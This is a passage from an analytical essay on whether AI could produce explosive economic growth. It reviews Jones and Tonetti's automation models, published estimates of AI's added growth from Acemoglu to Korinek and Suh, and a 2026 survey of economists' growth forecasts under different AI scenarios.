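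Jones and Tonetti simulate two futures. In one, AI continues the past pattern in private business. Growth in income per person rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant. The January version gave a similar figure for 2060, 19%.

In the other future, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth starts at 4.2%, passes 6% by 2030 and nears 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060. If growth keeps accelerating in the same way after 2040, it passes 30% in the early 2050s. In newer simulations, from the slides for Charles Jones's talk *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), growth is 13% in 2040.

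In the fast scenario, an explosion takes about 40 years from the time all machines begin to improve like computers. This interval is safer to use than the scenario's calendar years, because the simulation starts in 2020 and American growth has not jumped to 4.2% since then.

### When growth explodes

Whether growth explodes depends partly on the last few tasks. Jones and Tonetti consider three possibilities, because the historical data cannot tell them apart.

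| Tasks left to people in the long run | If AI continues the past | If all machines improve like computers |
|---|---|---|
| None after some date | Growth explodes after 2100 | Infinite income before 2060 |
| A share that keeps shrinking towards zero | Growth per person rises very slowly towards 19% a year | Infinite income before 2060 |
| 3% for ever | Growth eventually falls to about 0.5% a year | Growth speeds up for decades, then falls to about 0.5% |

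In the first future, the three paths look the same for the next 75 years, so slow growth for most of this century would not be evidence against an explosion in the next. In *Past Automation and Future AI*, a summary of a talk the two economists gave in February, Balsinde (2026) writes that income would become infinite in about two centuries if machines eventually do everything.

For the middle row, Jones and Tonetti derive a number that decides the outcome:

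Φ = λ/(1 − φ) × (θₗ + θₖ × s/(1 − s)).

The first factor is the ratio that Trammell and Korinek call r, here one third. In the long run s, capital's share of income, settles at about 36%, so s/(1 − s) is about 0.57. If Φ is above 1, growth explodes. If it is below 1, output per person ends up growing at

Φn / (1 − Φ),

where n is population growth. When AI continues the past, Φ is 0.95. With population growing by 1% a year, output per person eventually grows by 19% a year and total output by 20%. That is below the 30% threshold, but only just in terms of Φ, since 0.97 would be enough to pass it. The result also needs a population that never stops growing. At half a percent a year, total output would grow by 10%.

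Jones and Tonetti give a rough formula that shows how Φ depends on σ and on x, the share of remaining tasks that machines take over each year:

Φ ≈ (0.5% + x/(1 − σ)) / 3%.

The 0.5% is how fast people improve, and the 3% is current growth in total output.

| Remaining tasks automated per year | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85%, half the measured pace | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 1.7%, private business | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
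| 4%, the computer industry | 1.8 | 2.1 | 2.8 |

As the middle row shows, growth eventually exploded in the January version of this case but not in the March one because Jones and Tonetti had lowered σ from 0.5 to 0.3. Both σ and ChatGPT's 1.7% are so uncertain that the model cannot settle whether growth explodes if AI merely continues past trends. The model gives much stronger support to the conclusion that the process would take most of a century or longer.

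If people permanently kept 3% of tasks, explosive growth could not last forever, but income could still rise far more than the final growth rate of 0.5% suggests. With σ at 0.3, reducing people's share of tasks from today's 19% to 3% would raise income per person about 18-fold, even if people did not improve at all. This one-time rise in the level of income would take about 11 years at a growth rate of 30% a year.

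### Whether AI will follow the old pattern

The studies behind σ cover periods when wages and equipment prices changed gradually and only a few tasks moved from workers to machines at a time. If AI could do nearly every task, a modest fall in its cost might lead firms to automate a large share of them at once. Capital and labour would then look like close substitutes, even if it were no easier than before to substitute one task for another. The low estimates from these studies are therefore weak evidence about how well machines will replace people. Jones and Tonetti can accept this point, because it concerns the elasticity between capital and labour, not σ.

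An estimate from small changes can also understate bottlenecks. In the model in *Comment on Barnett (2025)*, consumers buy accounting and bricklaying, each of which uses both remote and on-site work. The overall elasticity then depends both on how easily each trade can replace on-site work and on how readily customers switch between trades. A very large supply of AI for remote work could change the balance between the two, making bottlenecks tighter than past data suggest.

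Bayesian Investor argues that σ stops mattering once the remaining weak links no longer involve human labour. On this view, AI differs from earlier machines because it can learn tasks in general, so it may quickly take over the long tail of tasks that have resisted automation. Jones and Tonetti suggest that some work, such as rewiring an old building or caring for a confused dementia patient overnight, will probably need people for at least several decades. Bayesian Investor expects AI to outperform people by about 2030 at whichever of these tasks growth depends on, and growth to reach at least 30% a year by 2040.

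The claim about σ is too strong. If machines did everything, the tasks they did worst would still hold back the rest, and energy could too. But labour could then be accumulated, so growth in the model explodes under full automation whatever the value of σ. The forecast for 2030 is harder to defend. Even if robots were capable enough by then, Denain and Rivière's estimates suggest that building enough of them would take most of another decade.

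In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) criticizes the January version more carefully. Ideas in the model improve machines by the same proportion at every task, but companies would have strong reasons to aim research at the bottlenecks. The model also has no separate kind of idea that improves AI itself, so it cannot represent AI that improves AI. Coey doubts that λ and φ would stay the same if AI helped scientists search past work and choose experiments.

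These are real omissions, and including most of them would make growth faster. Coey also suggests adding digital workers, a stock of AI labour that grows with investment. The model already counts AI as capital, so this addition would change less than it seems to. Growth would depend more on whether such workers were nearly as good at the hardest tasks as at the easy ones. If they were, f(i) would be much flatter than the one Jones and Tonetti fitted to the past, and automation could skip several of the 41-year halvings. Coey does not build the alternative model and admits that suggesting extensions is far easier than building them.

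In the model, world output growth of 30% a year would require machines to take over about 17% of the remaining tasks every year, if capital's share of income stays constant and σ is 0.3. That is ten times the historical pace and four times the computer industry's. With σ at 0.5 the required share is about 12%, as in the model of Aghion and colleagues, and with σ at 0.2 it is about 20%. Even large changes in σ matter less here than whether AI can speed up automation several times over.

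### Charles Jones's own view

Charles Jones has repeatedly argued that AI's effects could be large but slow to arrive. In slides for a seminar at the International Monetary Fund, he noted that AI could still have a large effect even if its full impact takes 30 years. In the abstract of his 2026 essay, he writes that growth will accelerate only once machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links. He summed up the simulations in the May talk by saying, "Growth could indeed explode — but slowly!" He also pointed out that self-driving cars were still spreading more than 20 years after the robot race that made them famous.

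In a post on Conversable Economist, Timothy Taylor, managing editor of the journal that published the essay, concludes from it that AI will probably have a modest effect on growth for a decade or two. His reading is fair for the next 20 years but omits the larger effect Jones expects later. In his February slides, Jones says that AI will change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020. He gives no probability that growth will pass 30%.

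## Economists' own forecasts and the 2026 survey

Few economists have put a probability on growth above 30% a year, but many have published growth forecasts, and nearly all of these are far below that level. How strongly these forecasts count against explosive growth depends on what kind of AI the economists had in mind, if they considered AI at all.

### Two polls on long-run growth

In the 2018 survey that Davidson cites, every expert was at least 90% sure that growth in income per person would average below 5% a year up to 2100. The survey did not ask about AI, so the answers don't show whether each expert had considered machines that replace workers and dismissed the idea, or had never thought about it.

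The 5% limit also allows for a short burst of explosive growth. If income per person grows by 2% a year for most of the period and by 30% a year for one decade, the average up to 2100 is roughly 5%. If the burst lasts five years, the average is only about 3.5%. An expert could therefore have been 90% sure of an average below 5% and still have expected a few explosive years, though probably few experts did.

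For its *AI and Productivity Growth* poll, the Kent Clark Center asked a panel of prominent economists, most of them at European universities, whether the use of AI over the next ten years would substantially raise growth in income per person in the United States and Western Europe over the following two decades. Of the 39 who answered, 17 agreed, 21 were uncertain and one disagreed. Five agreed that the effect would be substantially bigger than that of the internet, three disagreed and 31 were uncertain.

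Only Nicholas Bloom, whose estimates of diminishing returns to research appear throughout the reviews, disagreed with the first statement. He pointed out that growth has slowed since the 1950s despite many amazing innovations, and that ten years is too short for any big invention to change it. The second point is weaker because the question was about growth in the two decades after those ten years.

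The poll did not define "substantial", so an economist who expected an extra half a percentage point of growth could have agreed. Two panellists, Jan Eeckhout and John Vickers, said they were comparing growth with a world without AI. With that comparison, someone could agree without expecting growth to be faster than in the past. The answers show that economists were unsure about AI's effect on growth even on this modest scale, and they contain almost no information about 30% growth.

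### Estimates from 0.07 to 18

Cunningham collected 14 published estimates of how much AI will add to annual growth. Twelve of them, mostly from banks, international organisations and academic economists, lie between 0.07 and 2.8 percentage points. The other two are 18%, from a 2024 paper by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, and the 30% from GATE's default settings.

The lowest estimate comes from Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT and a Nobel laureate. He starts from a study which found that AI could help with about 20% of the tasks in the American economy. Another study suggests that firms could profitably automate 23% of those tasks within ten years. Together these give

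0.20 × 0.23 = 4.6% of all tasks.

AI saves 27% of the labour cost on each of these tasks, and 4.6% × 27% is about 1.2%. If labour makes up about 57% of the total cost of production, the gain is 0.71%, which is Acemoglu's published figure for ten years, or 0.07% a year. He suspects that even this is too high, because the early evidence comes from tasks that are easy to learn. Allowing for harder tasks lowers the ten-year gain to 0.53%.

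The method produces modest estimates even for much better AI. If AI helped with every task in the economy and saved the same 27% of labour costs, productivity would rise by about 15%, or 1.5% a year for a decade. Acemoglu treats AI as a cheaper way to do existing work, which is reasonable for the next ten years if AI remains an assistant. The argument for explosive growth depends on the possibility that an economy could build more workers, which he leaves out.

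Other economists multiply similar quantities and get larger results. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put their own values into Acemoglu's formula and get 0.68 percentage points a year, about ten times his figure. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) uses nearly the same values as Acemoglu for Europe, but its gains arrive within five years. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, assumes AI affects a larger part of the economy and the savings grow over time. Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Korinek suppose AI makes all cognitive workers 30% more productive. Such work accounts for about 60% of the economy, so output rises by 18% over ten years. They add another percentage point of growth a year because the same workers also innovate faster.

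| Estimate | Part of the economy affected | Gain in that part | Extra growth per year, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 4.6% of tasks | 27% of labour costs | 0.07 |
| Penn Wharton | About 10% of GDP, perhaps 15% later | 25% of labour costs, rising to 40% | 0.15 |
| IMF, for Europe | About 4.6% of tasks | 27% of labour costs | 0.2 |
| Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek | 60%, all cognitive work | 30% higher productivity | 2.8 |
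| Korinek and Suh | All tasks within 20 years | Machines replace workers | About 16 |

The figures are not strictly comparable, since some refer to total factor productivity and others to labour productivity or GDP. Cunningham lists Korinek and Suh's 18% as extra growth, but his summary of their paper describes it as the total growth rate, about ten times the usual rate. The extra growth is therefore closer to 16 percentage points.

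Korinek and Suh rank tasks by how much computing they require. AI can do every task below a certain level of difficulty, and that level rises exponentially. As long as some tasks are out of reach, scarce labour limits output, because tasks are poor substitutes for one another (σ is below 1). Once AI can do the hardest task, machines can replace labour everywhere and growth accelerates. Wages fall by about 85%, although everyone still has a job. If full automation takes five years instead of twenty, output doubles every four years, a growth rate of 19% a year. In a third scenario there is no hardest task, so automation never finishes.

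Even full automation therefore leaves growth well below 30% in this model. With the investment and depreciation in Davidson's example, 18% growth requires each dollar of capital to produce 92 cents of output a year, compared with $1.40 for 30% growth. Korinek and Suh's result supports the view that full automation would transform growth, but an economist can accept that view and still expect growth below 30%.

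Most of the gap between 0.07 and 18 comes from what the economists assume about AI. Acemoglu assumes it will do 4.6% of tasks after ten years, while Korinek and Suh assume it will do all of them after twenty. From estimates like these, Cunningham concluded that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics". If he is right, economists who make the same assumptions about AI should give similar forecasts.

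### Three scenarios for 2030

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* tests this by first describing the AI and then asking about the economy. Ezra Karger of the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and Otto Kuusela of the Forecasting Research Institute led the work, and Trammell is a co-author. Open Philanthropy funded it.

The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took respondents about eight hours on average. The final sample included 69 economists, 52 "AI experts" who work on AI in companies or on policy, 38 superforecasters with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, and 401 members of the public. The survey team had invited nearly 4,900 experts, so only a small fraction took part. Two of the 69 economists came from the group that the team had selected for being well known.

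Respondents read three descriptions of what AI might be able to do by the end of 2030. AI counted as having an ability only if it was as reliable as a human professional and its computing costs were no higher than that professional's salary. The descriptions covered only AI's abilities, so respondents had to judge for themselves how widely people would use it.

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
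| Freelance software work | Half of the jobs that take a person a day | Nearly all jobs of up to five days | Better than any human freelancer |
| Research | Good literature reviews | Steady improvements from largely automated laboratories | Years of research in months or days |
| Robots | Load a dishwasher in some homes, slowly | Do so in any American home at human speed | Do housework and plumbing in any home, and the most skilled factory work |
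| Economists' average probability | 39% | 47% | 14% |

The other groups gave the rapid scenario similar probabilities, with superforecasters at 13%, AI experts at 16% and the public at 18%. These answers predate most of the advances of 2026 and may already be too low. In February 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute put a shorter version of the questions to a separate panel that it surveys every month. The median economist on that panel gave the rapid scenario 20%, compared with 10% in the main survey. Some of the difference may come from who was on the panel.

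### Growth of 2.5%, or 3.5% with rapid progress

Respondents then forecast average US GDP growth for 2025–2029 and 2045–2049. They gave one forecast that allowed for everything they thought might happen, and one for each scenario. The table shows the median answers.

| | 2025–2029, overall | 2025–2029, rapid | 2045–2049, overall | 2045–2049, rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
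| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

The economists' forecast of 2.5% growth is close to the recent American average, but it still implies some effect from AI. The two official or institutional forecasts that the survey team used for comparison put growth in the late 2040s at 1.3% and 1.6%, mainly because the population is ageing, so the economists expect about a percentage point more. An economy that followed their rapid forecasts would be 25% larger by 2050 than one that grew at 2.5%.

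Still, 3.5% is below the average American growth rate from 1951 to 1973, which was about 4% a year. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* notes that no group forecast anything like the tenfold acceleration that Davidson considered. Even among AI experts, the group that expects the most growth, the median forecast is closer to 3% than to 10%.

### The chance of much faster growth

Respondents also gave 10th and 90th percentiles, because a median doesn't show what they think could happen in an unlikely case. For the late 2040s under rapid progress, the median economist's 10th percentile is 1% and 90th percentile is 7%, so a typical economist sees a one in ten chance that growth will be above 7%. The median AI expert's 90th percentile is 9.3%.

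Some respondents gave much higher estimates. A quarter of the economists put their 90th percentile for annual growth at 10% or more, and a quarter of the AI experts put theirs at about 16% or more. Those AI experts see at least a 10% chance of growth that would double the American economy in less than five years.

The survey team also pooled each group's forecasts into a single distribution. If AI progress is rapid, the probability of growth above 10% a year in the late 2040s is about 5% in the economists' pooled forecast and about 10% in the AI experts'. When the forecasts allow for all three scenarios, the probability falls to about 1% in both groups.

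The published distributions stop at 10% growth, so they give no probability for 30%. That probability cannot be higher than the one for 10%, so it is at most about 5% among economists under rapid progress and about 1% overall, and is presumably much lower. By comparison, Erdil and Besiroglu give about even odds of growth passing 30% if AI capable of full automation arrives.

Part of this gap comes from the survey's questions. They cover five-year averages, which smooth out short bursts. A single year of 30% growth would meet Epoch's definition of explosive growth if it happened worldwide. But if four years of 3% growth followed, the average would be about 8%, only slightly above the median economist's 90th percentile. The survey also leaves out 2030 to 2044. If firms adopted AI rapidly in the 2030s, growth could rise sharply and fall back before the second period began. One economist wrote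 that growth in the late 2040s would be much lower if the main wave of adoption had ended by 2045.

These differences explain only some of the gap. Most economists who expected very fast growth in the 2030s would probably also have given a higher probability to fast growth in the late 2040s, because they couldn't be sure of the timing.

### Why respondents expect so little

Economists most often cited slow and uneven adoption to explain their forecasts. They compared AI with electricity, cars and personal computers, which took decades to raise productivity noticeably. One wrote that the median manufacturing company took 50 years to switch to electricity, but expected AI to spread faster.

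That is a strong reason to expect little change by 2030, when even the rapid scenario would only just have arrived. It is a weaker reason for the late 2040s, because firms would by then have had 15 years or more to adopt AI that could do most jobs better than people. Another economist made a better argument for that period, which was that AI might have a level effect that was mostly complete after 25 years, so growth would already be slowing again.

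Respondents also mentioned trade wars, climate change, falling immigration and an ageing population. The last two matter a great deal in an economy that depends on human workers but much less if AI and robots can do most of the work, so they fit the slow scenario better than the rapid one. Respondents cited shortages of energy, chips and data centres too. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports that several economists doubted double-digit growth because no developed economy had ever sustained it.

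A few economists thought that GDP would miss much of the change. One noted that many uses of ChatGPT are free, and that AI could reduce the measured value of services such as medical diagnosis by lowering their price. The same economist worried that if the gains went to a small group, consumers would be unable to afford what AI could produce.

Others feared a catastrophe. One economist set the 10th percentile for the late 2040s at −100%, the survey's code for the end of human economic activity, and the best case at 20%. The respondent called that best case material utopia for all and acknowledged that the numbers had become somewhat meaningless. A median cannot show that a respondent finds both extremes plausible and the middle not especially likely.

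Respondents with the highest forecasts for 2030 mostly expected AI to bring scientific breakthroughs that would outweigh the obstacles. Some questioned whether American GDP would still be a useful measure, since it is unclear whether it would include production in space or whether the United States would still exist.

### Anchoring and other weaknesses

The survey showed respondents a graph of past growth next to each question. Its designers acknowledge that this may have led people to *anchor*, meaning to start from the historical figure and adjust too little.

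In the written explanations, one superforecaster expected that by 2050 practically any task would be "fully and cheaply automated" and that only the laws of physics would limit growth. For slow progress, this person forecast growth of 5.3% a year, the American average from 1949 to 1969, and for rapid progress doubled it to about 10%. Both figures are based on the post-war boom rather than on the automated economy the forecaster described.

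The checks on the data may have had a similar effect. The survey team flagged any median growth forecast above 30% as a possible typing error and invited the expert to review it. Respondents did not see the limit in advance and could keep their answers. Together, the checks barely changed the medians. The economists' rapid forecast for 2025–2029 fell from 3.5% to 3.3%, and the one for 2045–2049 stayed the same. But the checks would mainly have affected the few people who took explosive growth seriously, and changes to their answers would not show up in the medians.

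The sample also contained too many junior and European economists, so the survey team gave more weight to senior and North American ones. This lowered the rapid forecast for the late 2040s from 4.0% to 3.5%. The economists on the institute's monthly panel also forecast 4.0%. None of these adjustments brings the median close to 30%, so the low forecasts do not depend on the details of the method. Anchoring is a more serious problem because it could have affected nearly everyone.

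### Do they disagree about AI or about the economy?

To find out why forecasts differ, the survey team split up their *variance*, a measure of how widely they spread. The team fitted a bell curve to each economist's percentiles, once for the overall forecast and once for the rapid scenario. These two curves and the economist's probability for the rapid scenario imply a third distribution, for slow or moderate progress. The team then pooled the distributions and divided the total variance into four parts.

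| Source of the spread in economists' growth forecasts | 2025–2029 | 2045–2049 |
|---|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% | 75.3% |
| Disagreement between economists about growth within a scenario | 16.1% | 19.4% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 5.0% |
| Disagreement between economists about which scenario will happen | 0.3% | 0.3% |

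Most of the spread in the forecasts comes from each economist's own stated uncertainty rather than from disagreement among them. About 98% of the disagreement is about how much the economy would grow with a given kind of AI, and only about 2% is about how quickly AI will improve. This seems to contradict Cunningham directly.

Economists' disagreement about how likely rapid AI progress is has little effect on the spread of their growth forecasts, largely because most respondents think that even excellent AI would change growth only slightly. Suppose one economist gives the rapid scenario a 7% chance and another gives it 20%, roughly the lower and upper quartiles. If both think rapid progress would add one percentage point to growth, their overall forecasts differ by only 0.13 points. If both thought it would add 27 points, taking growth from 3% to 30%, their forecasts would differ by 3.5 points.

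The three scenarios are also broad. "Rapid" covers everything from AI that barely exceeds the moderate description to AI far beyond human ability. Two economists who imagine different points in that range may give different growth forecasts, and under this method the difference counts as disagreement about the economy. The survey team concedes the problem but considers it minor, because the written explanations suggest that most respondents understood the scenarios in similar ways. Those who departed from the descriptions usually assumed faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics. This matters for explosive growth because slow robotics would leave physical work as a bottleneck.

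Cunningham and the survey can both be right, because they compare different things. He collected published estimates from models, and the models' assumptions about AI's abilities explain most of the range in those estimates. The survey records what economists predict when they use their own judgement about adoption, politics and other factors the models leave out. Its results are good evidence that most economists would not expect explosive growth even if they were told to assume much better AI.

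Economists who consider rapid progress more likely do not expect it to have a much larger effect on growth than other economists do. Those who gave it an above-average probability forecast 3.3% growth under rapid progress for 2025–2029, while the rest forecast 3.5%. For the late 2040s, the first group forecast 4.0% and the rest 3.3%.

### Is the rapid scenario full automation?

The rapid scenario comes close to describing AI that can do every job. In it, AI matches or beats people at research, software, office work and running companies, while robots handle household tasks and the most demanding factory jobs. The computing costs no more than a human salary. However, the description omits surgery, nursing and most construction work, for example, and sets no limit on the price of a robot. Respondents also picked whichever scenario fitted best, so a world that fell somewhat short of the description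 could still count as rapid.

The other answers suggest that economists imagined an economy that still needed people. Under rapid progress, they expected 55% of adults to be working or looking for work in 2050, compared with about 62% today, and unemployment of only 6%. They expected workers to receive 45% of business output, down from about 55%, whereas in the growth models with full automation workers' share falls towards zero.

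Their growth forecasts imply something similar. They put the American economy in 2050 about 40% larger than in the slow scenario. In the bottleneck formula, if displaced workers and machines stay idle, unlimited AI labour would produce that gain by taking over about 30% of tasks if σ is 0.5, or 55% if σ is 0.3. If AI took over every task, the formula would set no limit on the gain. Economists therefore forecast growth as if AI did a third or a half of the work, either because they thought it could not do the rest or because they thought people would not let it.

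A shortage of robots can explain low growth before 2030 but not so easily in the late 2040s, since Denain and Rivière's estimates would leave enough time to build a billion humanoids. That leaves slow adoption, regulation and a preference for human work as the main reasons AI that could do nearly everything might still do only half of it.

Respondents who expected faster growth also expected fewer people to work. About a quarter of the economists forecast growth of at least 5% for 2025–2029 under rapid progress, and their median forecast for the share of adults in the labour force in 2050 was 47%. Among the rest, the median was 58%. The difference is consistent with the first group picturing AI replacing workers and the second picturing AI helping them, but the survey did not ask about this directly.
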